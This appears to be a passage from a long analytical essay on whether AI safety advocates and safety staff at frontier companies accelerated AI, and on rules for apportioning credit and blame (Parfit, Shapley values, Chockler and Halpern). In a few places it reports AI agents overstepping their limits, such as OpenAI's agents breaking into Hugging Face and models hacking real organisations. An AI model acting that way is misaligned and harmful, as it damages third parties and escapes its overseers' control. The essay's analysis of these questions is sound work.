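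If Tadepalli is right, software progress still depends heavily on chips, which supports the defender. A related limit is that some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, so researchers can't benefit from them without more computing power. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, concludes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this limit would probably slow self-improvement only slightly. He bases this partly on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

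So fewer chips would probably make the last stretch slower, as the defender claims. But the defender also assumes that the early speed-up left the world with fewer chips when AI became nearly dangerous, and that assumption is weak. Sales of AI chips surged after ChatGPT's release, and companies have built data centres very quickly since. The speed-up seems to have brought much of the hardware forward along with the models, and to that extent it gained the field little extra time in the last stretch.

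### Obvious and hidden problems

The calendar and response models may each be right about different kinds of safety work. In an August 2026 comment on *What just happened?*, the LessWrong user Raemon drew on AI safety writer Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems. People outside the field can easily see and understand a legible problem, such as a chatbot that insults customers or an agent that hacks another company. An illegible problem is hard even for many researchers to state or recognise.

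Raemon argued that companies will work on legible problems without encouragement, since those problems embarrass them and cost them money. Solving one early therefore doesn't give the world more time to benefit from the solution. Sooner or later something like the Hugging Face break-in happens, executives and politicians notice, and researchers have a real case to study. If safety researchers had never helped the companies move faster, they would have had about as much time after that event, and people would have spent more years beforehand on the illegible problems. Even if most of that work failed, researchers would know more of the dead ends. Raemon expects commercially useful safety work to do more harm than good unless someone has a specific argument to the contrary, such as a sound overhang argument.

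Another commenter replied that Raemon had treated two degrees of legibility as one. A problem can be obvious enough that a company wants to fix it but not obvious enough that the whole world stops and waits for a solution. Raemon's claim that the world gets the same amount of time holds only if the world stops. If companies keep building while they work on the problem, an early start can determine whether the solution is ready in time. The commenter still accepted a weaker version of the argument. The more obvious a problem is, the more likely other people are to work on it, so one researcher adds less by joining them and may do more good by making hidden problems obvious.

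So far, the reply is right about pausing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the industry did not pause. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks that November, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

A third participant thought the discussion had overlooked how much companies depend on solving the obvious problems. A company that can't get its current model to behave can't sell it without risking lawsuits and regulation, and without the income it will struggle to pay for the next one. Solving such a problem early can therefore speed the company up. RLHF is an example, since it made a cautious company more willing to release a chatbot under its own name.

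A lost year does the most damage to work on hidden problems. Customers don't complain about these problems and scandals don't draw money to them, so the effort spent on them depends mostly on how long a few people have had to think. They also include much of the theoretical work that Nate Soares believes needs decades of serial time. If he is right, the early advocates' speed-up did little harm in areas like refusing harmful requests, where companies hired researchers as soon as they needed them. It did much more harm in areas where a few dozen people were working in 2015 and hardly anyone would have paid for more researchers.

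## What are safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies worth?

Many of the early field's recruits now work for the companies building AGI. If they make those companies much safer, that helps offset any time lost because the field sped up AI. If the companies would have behaved about the same without these employees, the field has mostly given the companies talented staff and a better reputation.

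Employees who worry about AI can do safety research on the strongest models, influence what the company decides, tell the public or governments what they see, and help the company set an example for its rivals. How much this is worth depends on who would otherwise have the job and what that person would do with it.

### Four ways to help from inside

Safety researchers join companies mainly for access to models, computing power and colleagues who know how the systems work. Joining adds most if the company would otherwise leave the job empty or fill it with someone much worse. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 forum essay, says there were then more qualified people than alignment jobs. If so, taking one of those jobs added only the difference between the company's first choice and its second. Funders now complain of a shortage of people,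 so each hire should matter more, but the people companies hire are also more likely to have otherwise worked at an outside group such as Redwood Research.

Some jobs are harder to fill well. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy since 2019, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. Without him, Anthropic would have found somebody else to do this, but few candidates had spent as long thinking about how an AI's values might go wrong.

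For employees who hope to influence decisions, convictions matter more than skill. To have influence, they must hold a position that would otherwise go to someone who would argue the other way, and the company must be willing to change its plans. Open Philanthropy's 2017 board seat at OpenAI met the first condition, but the board's most important decision, firing Sam Altman as CEO in 2023, was reversed within days.

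Safety-minded employees add value by informing the public only if they know something outsiders can't find out and are more willing to reveal it than their replacements would be. Outsiders may soon be able to do part of this job. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give evaluators from organisations such as METR lasting access much like an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators are to check that the company follows its own safety practices and to report incidents. They don't depend on the company for promotion, so they should find it easier than its staff to publish bad news.

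Setting an example depends on the whole company, not just its safety team. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls setting an example a "Race to the Top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how it works in recruiting. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

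Setting an example works only if rivals would not have adopted the practice anyway, and it works best for a company at the front. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so an engineer who makes Claude more capable both strengthens Anthropic's example and speeds up AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because Anthropic's safety standard is still woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could give rivals a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

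Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that Anthropic's example may have little effect on other companies unless they trust and talk to one another (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026).

### What if everyone who is worried left?

Holden Karnofsky has made the best-known case for staying. He joined Anthropic in 2025 after running Open Philanthropy and gave his reasons that July in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company.

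Many critics picture AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. On this view, joining in is like littering, because the world would be better if everyone who thinks that way stopped. Karnofsky accepts this as a moral rule but denies that it fits AI. He thinks too many people building AI don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and don't want to slow down. If Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious people.

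He then imagines that everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stays away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would get the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the world would be worse off overall.

Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress suggests what "slight" might mean. The table assumes that the remaining companies take over all the departing companies' computers but can't replace the people who leave. It shows the delay for three guesses at the share of capabilities labour that leaves. The last column shows how far the safety field's yearly output could fall before the loss cancelled the benefit of the extra time.

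| Share of labour that leaves | Delay if AGI was 3 years away | Delay if AGI was 10 years away | Fall in safety output that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 month | 3 months | 3% |
| 10% | 2 months | 7 months | 6% |
| 30% | 8 months | 26 months | 18% |

Karnofsky's "slight" fits the first two rows. In those cases leaving would do more harm than good, because the safety field would almost certainly lose at least 6% of its output if it gave up all its jobs and model access inside the companies. If the share is 30%, the answer is less clear. The true share is unknown, and a headcount would understate it if worried people hold many of the senior posts. The calculation also overstates the delay by treating all progress as progress in software, and it counts only the extra person-years of work that a delay allows. Someone who agrees with Nate Soares that alignment needs decades of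 unhurried work would value the extra months more.

Karnofsky's argument is about 2025, when several companies could replace anyone who left. It is a much weaker defense of the decisions made from 2015 to 2020. When Dario Amodei led the training of GPT-3, no other company was close to matching it, and the departure of a few people worried about AI risk might have delayed the industry by a year.

The argument also shows only that leaving would do little good. To argue that staying does much good, Karnofsky relies on three things he thinks only a competitive frontier company can do: develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on rivals by winning recruits and customers through responsible behaviour, and collect evidence about how powerful models behave in use.

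Karnofsky compares the first of these with Open Philanthropy's campaign for farm animals. Advocates had been trying to turn people vegan or ban factory farming. The foundation paid them to seek promises from grocers and fast food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters were sometimes enough to get a promise, and by his rough estimate the companies have kept at least half of their promises. He says the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies. By the same reasoning, safety staff can get an AI company to accept cheap measures but not ones that would make it lose the race. He sees no way to make the risk very low without governments, which could make every company follow the same rules.

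A cheap measure is also easier for rivals to invent themselves. If a filter against dangerous requests costs little and spares a company embarrassment, rivals would probably have built one before long, so the staff who built it first deserve credit only for the months in between.

### The employee statement and Amodei's measures

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would let the world deliberately slow AI down. More than 1,200 people signed within a day or so (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386.

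Clark notes in *Import AI 467* that the signatories of the open letter included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also signed. Two co-founders of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, added comments. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for preparations rather than a slowdown now.

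A week later Congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the statement and called for mandatory rules. This is some evidence that staff can inform governments, though he gave as much space to recent incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked real organisations. Still, the same statement from 1,386 people who had never worked on a frontier model would probably have carried less weight. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* made this argument in 2023, noting that that year's one-sentence statement on extinction listed prominent AI scientists and company heads ahead of Eliezer Yudkowsky. If everyone worried about AI had avoided the industry, governments would hear from AI experts that there was nothing to fear.

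The statement also counts somewhat against Karnofsky's picture of the race. Its signatories say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the prisoner's dilemma he rejected a year earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and reported that Sam Altman had also discussed the need to slow down. So at least some leaders of rival companies would slow down if the others did. Karnofsky could answer that one or two well-funded developers who disagree are enough to keep the race going. Those developers need not be American, since Amodei puts the best Chinese models no more than six to twelve months behind American ones.

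On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment. He said the company would wait longer if it needed to. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he also described pausing model launches and letting in the outside evaluators he had promised in September.

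Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using its model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

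The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants governments to impose would provide much less than the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

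For a safety field of 1,100 people, a delay of two to three days is worth six to nine person-years of work, and a delay of two to four weeks would be worth 40 to 85. These figures leave out whatever Anthropic's own staff achieve in the six weeks. Paul Christiano thinks his own early work sped AI up by a few days, which is about as long as the shorter delay. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) thought the announcement had other, larger costs, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

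Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, called Amodei's offer "so lame I can hardly find words for it" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks at most. Another commenter on the announcement asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to use its computers for other work anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is a reason to want employees willing to do that.

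Amodei's decision is better evidence for the value of a worried chief executive than of worried staff. In September he gave two reasons for slowing down: the growing role of AI in building AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Any chief executive could see both, but few others acted on them, which suggests that his convictions mattered. It is unclear how much his employees contributed to the decision.

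### Departures, incidents and silence

Safety staff at OpenAI seem to have lost most of their arguments in 2024. That May, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team that was supposed to get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic, and Schulman followed in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI.

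If people as senior as Leike and Sutskever could not get what OpenAI had publicly promised, a new recruit should not expect to do better. OpenAI's models stayed at the frontier after the two men left. Karnofsky's supporters can cite this as evidence that leaving does little to slow a company, and his critics as evidence that the people who left had not been holding OpenAI back.

But leaving can also be useful. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which produced one of the sharpest assessments of Anthropic's delay. If he had never worked at OpenAI, he would have had less to tell the public, and fewer people would have listened.

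The incidents of 2026 happened at companies with some of the world's largest safety teams. Amodei wrote that events like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team that summer to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided something as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

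These incidents show that a large safety team is not enough to stop a company from running dangerous experiments carelessly. They don't show that safety teams are useless, because nobody knows how many other incidents the teams prevented. Benton's decision that he could do more from outside is also informative, because he had seen the work from inside.

Working at a company can change what people believe, or at least what they will say. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, uses himself as an example in *What just happened?*. Before ChatGPT, when few people discussed whether the field was too reluctant to criticise AGI companies, he strongly downvoted a post on the subject. He thinks he did so out of fear of alienating OpenAI, and he is now horrified by it. He also searched for public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while he worked there, and found only an endorsement of its safety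 team. Ngo thinks people took Christiano's presence and his good record of predictions as a reason to trust the company's strategy. An employee's silence can therefore do harm even if their research is good.

An employee who sees the company do something alarming usually hears an explanation that outsiders don't. The explanation may be right, or the company's leaders may just be persuasive, but the employee will feel reassured either way. Employees who own shares in the company have another reason to accept it. How often people's values change is uncertain. One participant in a forum debate thought that many effective altruists who had taken well-paid jobs to give money away had kept their values, but admitted having no data. The altruists' employers also had less reason to object to those values than an AI company might.

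Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks internal political leverage is now a weak reason to join a frontier company. OpenAI's history supports him, since its employees used their leverage in 2023 to bring Altman back. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its new shareholders may be less patient with delays than its founders. Staff may still have influence when they act together, as they did in the July statement, but one more worried employee adds little to that influence.

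Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, points out that people who join a company get credit for papers, policies and models, while someone who turns down a job gets none, so any tally of achievements will favour joining. Staying out of capabilities work can be worth a good deal. If about 3,000 people are advancing the frontier and AGI is ten years away, each brings it forward by a little over a day on average. Staying out would give a safety field of 1,100 people that extra day, which adds up to about three and a half person-years of work, or roughly a third of what one safety researcher does in ten years. The benefit shrinks to almost nothing if the company quickly hires someone as good.

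### Capabilities work done for safety reasons

Some people take capabilities jobs because they think a careful company should be ahead. The case for this is weaker than the case for doing safety research, because their work speeds up AI directly and helps safety only through what the company does with its position. Christiano, by contrast, worked on RLHF because he meant the technique itself to make AI safer.

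One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote in a forum discussion that the job reduces the risk of human extinction on balance, but saw around a 25% chance that it is "a horrible mistake" and immensely harmful. The same person thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. On this view, the job's value depends almost entirely on Anthropic being better than its rivals.

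Even if taking a job at Anthropic has a 75% chance of doing good, its expected effect is negative if the harm in the bad case is more than three times the benefit in the good one. The benefit is probably modest, since one engineer only slightly improves the odds that the more careful company leads. The harm could be about the same size if it is just one engineer's share of a faster race, in which case the job is worth taking. But if Anthropic's success also persuades governments and rivals that racing is safe, the harm could easily be several times larger.

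A commenter on Amodei's announcement offered illustrative numbers for Anthropic as a whole, in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome by about seven percentage points compared with stopping alone. Staying is better overall only if the faster race it helps to cause lowers that chance by less than seven points.

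*I Would Have Solved Alignment* defends this kind of work more broadly. It says AI could be slowed by government rules that bind everyone, by agreements among companies, or by individuals who withdraw by refusing capabilities jobs, keeping alignment research secret or declining to invest in AI. The essay opposes only individual withdrawal, because the people who withdraw are the ones who care about the risk. Without them there would be fewer alignment jobs, and companies would pay less attention to outside alignment research. It asks readers to estimate how much time withdrawal gains, and predicts that the answer will be disappointing.

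A long reply accepted most of the costs but rejected the general rule, arguing that people should weigh each case and keep checking after they join. Someone who goes to OpenAI to argue for safety should ask some months later what they are working on, whether they have argued for anything, and whether colleagues are changing their mind in ways they would once have rejected. The reply also argued that the essay had missed the cases where silence is plainly right. If an idea is important, someone building AGI will find it eventually, and alignment researchers can then work with it openly. Until then, they lose little by thinking about it in private.

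The essay's defence was that people should stop worrying about AI timelines altogether and ask only how to make AI go better. It argued that fear makes people doubt uncertain benefits while believing equally uncertain harms. That may be true of some alignment researchers. But losing time is one of the main ways AI can go worse, so a person can't judge how to make it go better while ignoring lost time. The reply's advice is harder to follow but seems right, at least for people who can answer its questions honestly while their employer is paying them.

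### Facts that would show staff had changed an outcome

The best evidence that staff influenced a company's decisions would be a dated plan to train or release a model, a dated objection from staff, and a later plan that differs to the company's disadvantage. Such records exist, and Musk's lawsuit showed that a court can make them public. Anthropic's delay will soon provide a test. If the company publishes the higher standard it says it adopted, and the outside evaluators confirm in January that its next model met the standard before pretraining began, the delay was a real constraint. If pretraining starts after six weeks with no such report, the sceptical commenter's explanation becomes more likely.

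To judge how much credit staff deserve for safety research, it helps to know how long someone outside the company took to produce the same result independently. Karnofsky's example of concrete safety work is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. If rivals adopted something similar and credited Anthropic, the staff who built the filters would deserve credit for most of the benefit if nobody else had been close, but little if three companies were already testing their own versions.

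Influence on governments should leave traces in drafts and testimony. Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry after Anthropic committed to outside evaluators. A draft of the accord that cited Anthropic's commitment would be evidence that one influenced the other. Without such a draft, the timing is equally consistent with officials reacting to the Hugging Face attack.

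The companies' own recruiting records could help test whether one company's example influences its rivals. They could show how many candidates turned down a rival because it lacked a safety practice, and whether the rival then adopted it. The best test would be a demanding practice, such as a 14-day wait, because companies often copy easy ones for other reasons.

Comparing the number of incidents at companies with large and small safety teams could mislead, because a team that looks harder for problems finds more of them, and a company that values openness reports more of what it finds. The comparison would be fair only if the same outsiders tested every company's models in the same way.

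## How should credit and blame be divided when many people caused an outcome?

Records like these could show that a company's staff helped to change a decision, but other people will usually have helped too. For example, the early advocates helped DeepMind get started, but so did its founders and investors. To work out how much of DeepMind's speed-up of AI to attribute to the advocates, a critic needs a rule for dividing one effect among several causes, and different rules can give different answers about the same facts.

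### Removing one party at a time

The simplest is the but-for test, named after the lawyer's question of whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

impact of a party = value of the world − value of the world without that party

Every estimate of a speed-up is a subtraction of this kind.

The test is a good guide for someone choosing what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit makes the case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other lives elsewhere, alone. If all five go to the mine and split the credit equally, each has saved twenty lives, so joining looks better than saving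 ten. But the other four would have rescued the miners anyway, so the fifth person saves no one by joining, and the ten others die.

Parfit then supposes that only four people are available and that one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. If that person leaves, all hundred miners die, but dividing credit equally makes leaving look better because each rescuer's share is only twenty-five lives. The but-for test gives the right answer in both cases, and in the second it credits each rescuer with all hundred lives. Parfit sees no objection to that, because each of them saves a hundred people with the others' help.

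Adding up these credits counts the same lives more than once, so the four rescuers are credited with four hundred lives in total. Sempere gives an example in which claiming full credit leads people to choose badly. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If they fund the joint project, each can truthfully claim all 15 units, because the project would have failed without their money. Both prefer 15 to 10, so they choose the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of the 20 that the two separate projects would have produced.

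If DeepMind needed both Demis Hassabis and Peter Thiel's money to start, then Hassabis and Thiel each caused all of its speed-up of AI, as did anyone else it could not have done without. A critic who blamed each of them for all of it and added up the results would get a total several times larger than the actual speed-up.

The but-for test can also leave no one with credit or blame. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so removing either of them changes little, and by this test neither deserves any credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to GPT-2. He imagines ten people who each reproduce and publish the model, when all the damage comes from the first release. By the test, none of the ten made any difference, because the other nine would have done it. Musk argued the same way when he said of Tesla's robot that someone else would build it. That argument would excuse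 everyone in a race with many competitors.

### What people do together

Parfit thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. He imagines two people who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made him worse off, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

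The set of people counted as causing the harm needs a limit, because Parfit, the victim in his own example, would also have lived if his two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire is not to blame. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

For the early field, considering the contributors together makes more sense than considering one advocate at a time. Removing any one advocate might have changed little, because others could have stepped in, but removing Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the summit and the donors together might have changed a great deal.

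The smallest-group rule also has problems. If five people stand on the platform and four are enough, any two of them could have doomed the miners by staying away, so there are ten different smallest groups. Parfit admits that the rule needs adding to. The rule also leaves out people who helped someone indispensable. Suppose a company needs its founder and either of two investors. The founder alone could have prevented the company from existing, so the smallest group is just the founder, and neither investor is included even though the company needed one of them.

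Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he argues that we need only consider single acts once we separate what would in fact be best from what a person has reason to believe. If two gunmen shoot the same person without knowing about each other, each has reason to think he is ending a life, so he is to blame even though he made no difference. If they agreed to shoot beforehand, each made it more likely that the other would fire.

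Other philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake to consider acts one at a time. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that Frank Jackson sees no mistake in this for consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects. Eggleston thinks it is a mistake, but that Parfit's way of rejecting it commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part in something can matter morally.

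Under Parfit's later view, the claim that others would have built the same thing excuses a founder only if he had good reason to be sure of it and his own company did not make the others hurry. OpenAI's founders started it partly out of fear of Google, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then made Google hurry.

Two other mistakes Parfit describes are ignoring tiny chances and ignoring tiny effects, which matter when they touch millions of people or when many people take the same chance. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon, given enough reactors with enough parts. A speed-up of a few days, like the one Christiano attributes to himself, is a small effect, but it touches everyone who would be affected by AGI.

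### Averaging over every order of arrival

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in the early 1950s that avoids both double counting and vanishing credit. If the parties arrive one at a time, each party's credit, called its Shapley value, is the value it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose A and B are both necessary to create a company worth 1. Whoever arrives first adds nothing alone, and whoever arrives second completes the company and gets 1. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/2, while the but-for test gives each of them 1.

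For the founder who needs either of two investors, X and Y, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the company |
|---|---|
| Founder, X, Y | X |
| Founder, Y, X | Y |
| X, founder, Y | Founder |
| Y, founder, X | Founder |
| X, Y, founder | Founder |
| Y, X, founder | Founder |

The founder completes the company in four of the six possible orders and each investor in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The but-for test gives shares of 1, 0 and 0, because the company would still exist if either investor alone dropped out. With ten interchangeable investors, the founder's share rises to 10/11 and each investor's falls to 1/110. An investor in DeepMind therefore deserves a larger share for investing in 2010, when hardly anyone else would, than for investing in 2012, when others were becoming interested.

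Sempere argues for the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide credit that has four properties. The shares always add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party who never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's share of two combined effects is the sum of its shares in each. The Shapley value gives Newton and Leibniz each half the credit for calculus, and gives each of the ten people who published GPT-2 a tenth of the blame for the damage.

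It also ignores who came first. Sempere describes a donor who waits until someone else has given, then treats that gift as background and claims credit for the whole result. Similarly, an engineer who made ChatGPT pleasant to use could treat GPT-3 as background and claim credit for the whole surge of investment, and someone who founded a safety organisation in 2023 could treat twenty years of earlier advocacy the same way.

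Sempere goes further and recommends that people choose what to do by their Shapley value. Alice and Bob would then each choose a separate project worth 10 over a 7.5 share of the joint one. That works if they decide at the same time and by the same rule. But if Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice's share of it is still 7.5, so she would fund her separate project and the world would get 10 units instead of 15. The fifth rescuer at the mine would also choose wrongly, joining the rescue because a share of twenty miners is more than ten other lives.

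Another objection, as Sempere himself shows, is that the result depends on whom we list as a party. For example, an Indian state might vaccinate 30% of its ten million people, and a charity's reminders might raise this to 35%, or 500,000 more people. If the government is one party, the charity gets credit for half of the increase, or 250,000 people. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one-eleventh, or about 45,000.

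The same thing happens with DeepMind. If we count its three founders separately and treat all three as necessary, each investor's share falls from 1/6 to 1/20, although nobody acted differently. Adding chip makers, or the inventors of the neural network, would shrink everyone's share further. A critic can therefore raise the investors' share of the blame by listing few parties, and a defender can lower it by listing many. Neither list is wrong, so a Shapley value means little unless its author says which parties were counted and why.

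Calculating Shapley values also requires a value for every combination of parties. Three parties make eight combinations and ten make 1,024, and all but the one that happened must be imagined. People's estimates of how much the early advocates sped up AI vary widely, even though they require imagining only one such history, AI without those advocates. The Shapley value is better suited to small, well-understood groups and to people who are working together. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends it for cooperation, where it stops people from claiming too much credit, but DeepMind and OpenAI were rivals.

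### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the observation that a voter seems more responsible for a 6–5 victory than for an 11–0 one. They count how many other things would have had to be different before the outcome depended on the party in question. If that number is N, the party's degree of responsibility is

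1 / (N + 1)

One way to measure a voter's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter could decide the result. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have had to switch first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Anyone who did not help cause the result has a responsibility of 0.

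The founder in the earlier example has a responsibility of 1. Each investor has 1/2, because the company would have needed that investor if the other had not invested. The table compares the rules on four cases.

| Case | But-for test | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, both needed | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Two parties, either enough | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
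| Founder and either of two investors | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Five rescuers, four needed | 0 each | 1/5 each | 1/2 each |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they cannot serve as shares of a fixed total. Their advantages are that a party with a substitute still bears some responsibility, and that the calculation needs only the nearest alternative history in which the party would have been decisive.

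Chockler and Halpern point out flaws in their own rule. It gives a responsibility of 1 to both the voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although the latter can fairly say that ninety-nine others voted the same way. It also assigns equal responsibility to two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that then collapses, and Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the parties to fix this. The Shapley value has the same fault if the porch would have held either load alone. This matters for DeepMind because introducing a founder to an investor takes an evening and building the company takes years, but a rule based only on whether each was necessary will treat them alike.

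### What people could have known

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew before acting. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it bears all the responsibility for the death and the others bear none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

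Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel shows how much responsibility and blame can differ. The table uses invented probabilities to represent what a well-informed person might have believed in 2010.

| Situation | Probability | Responsibility of the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind comes to nothing | 90% | 0 |
| DeepMind speeds up AI, but another investor would have stepped in | 5% | 1/2 |
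| DeepMind speeds up AI, and nobody else would have paid | 5% | 1 |

The degree of blame for the introduction is 5% of 1/2 plus 5% of 1, which is 0.075. Someone who now knows that DeepMind succeeded can drop the first row. The two remaining situations are equally likely, so that person would average 1/2 and 1 and get 0.75, which is ten times as high.

The fair standard may be what Yudkowsky ought to have known, rather than what he believed or what we know now. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. Judged by their own beliefs, the doctor is blameless, but a lawyer will argue that the danger was in the medical literature. Different legal theories have used all three standards.

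DeepMind's founders were open about wanting to build AGI, so anyone who helped them in 2010 could have known their aim but could hardly have predicted their success. By 2015, Google had bought DeepMind, and it was clear that people who took AGI seriously might respond by trying to build it. Someone who spent that year persuading billionaires that AGI was the most important thing in the world therefore had more reason to expect a company like OpenAI than anyone had in 2010.

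Degree of blame can also account for uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbour catches one, which costs him $300. There is a 2/3 chance he would have caught it anyway, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and a fair payment would be $100. If the advocates had raised the chance of a lab like OpenAI appearing by the end of 2015 from 20% to 60%, then, once it had appeared, their degree of blame would be 2/3.

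Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and that a moral judgement needs both. Parfit describes one view in which blame depends partly on how much harm a person did, and another, which he finds more convincing, in which it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. The early advocates were trying to prevent a catastrophe, so on the second view most of them deserve little blame, even if the world would have been better off without their work.

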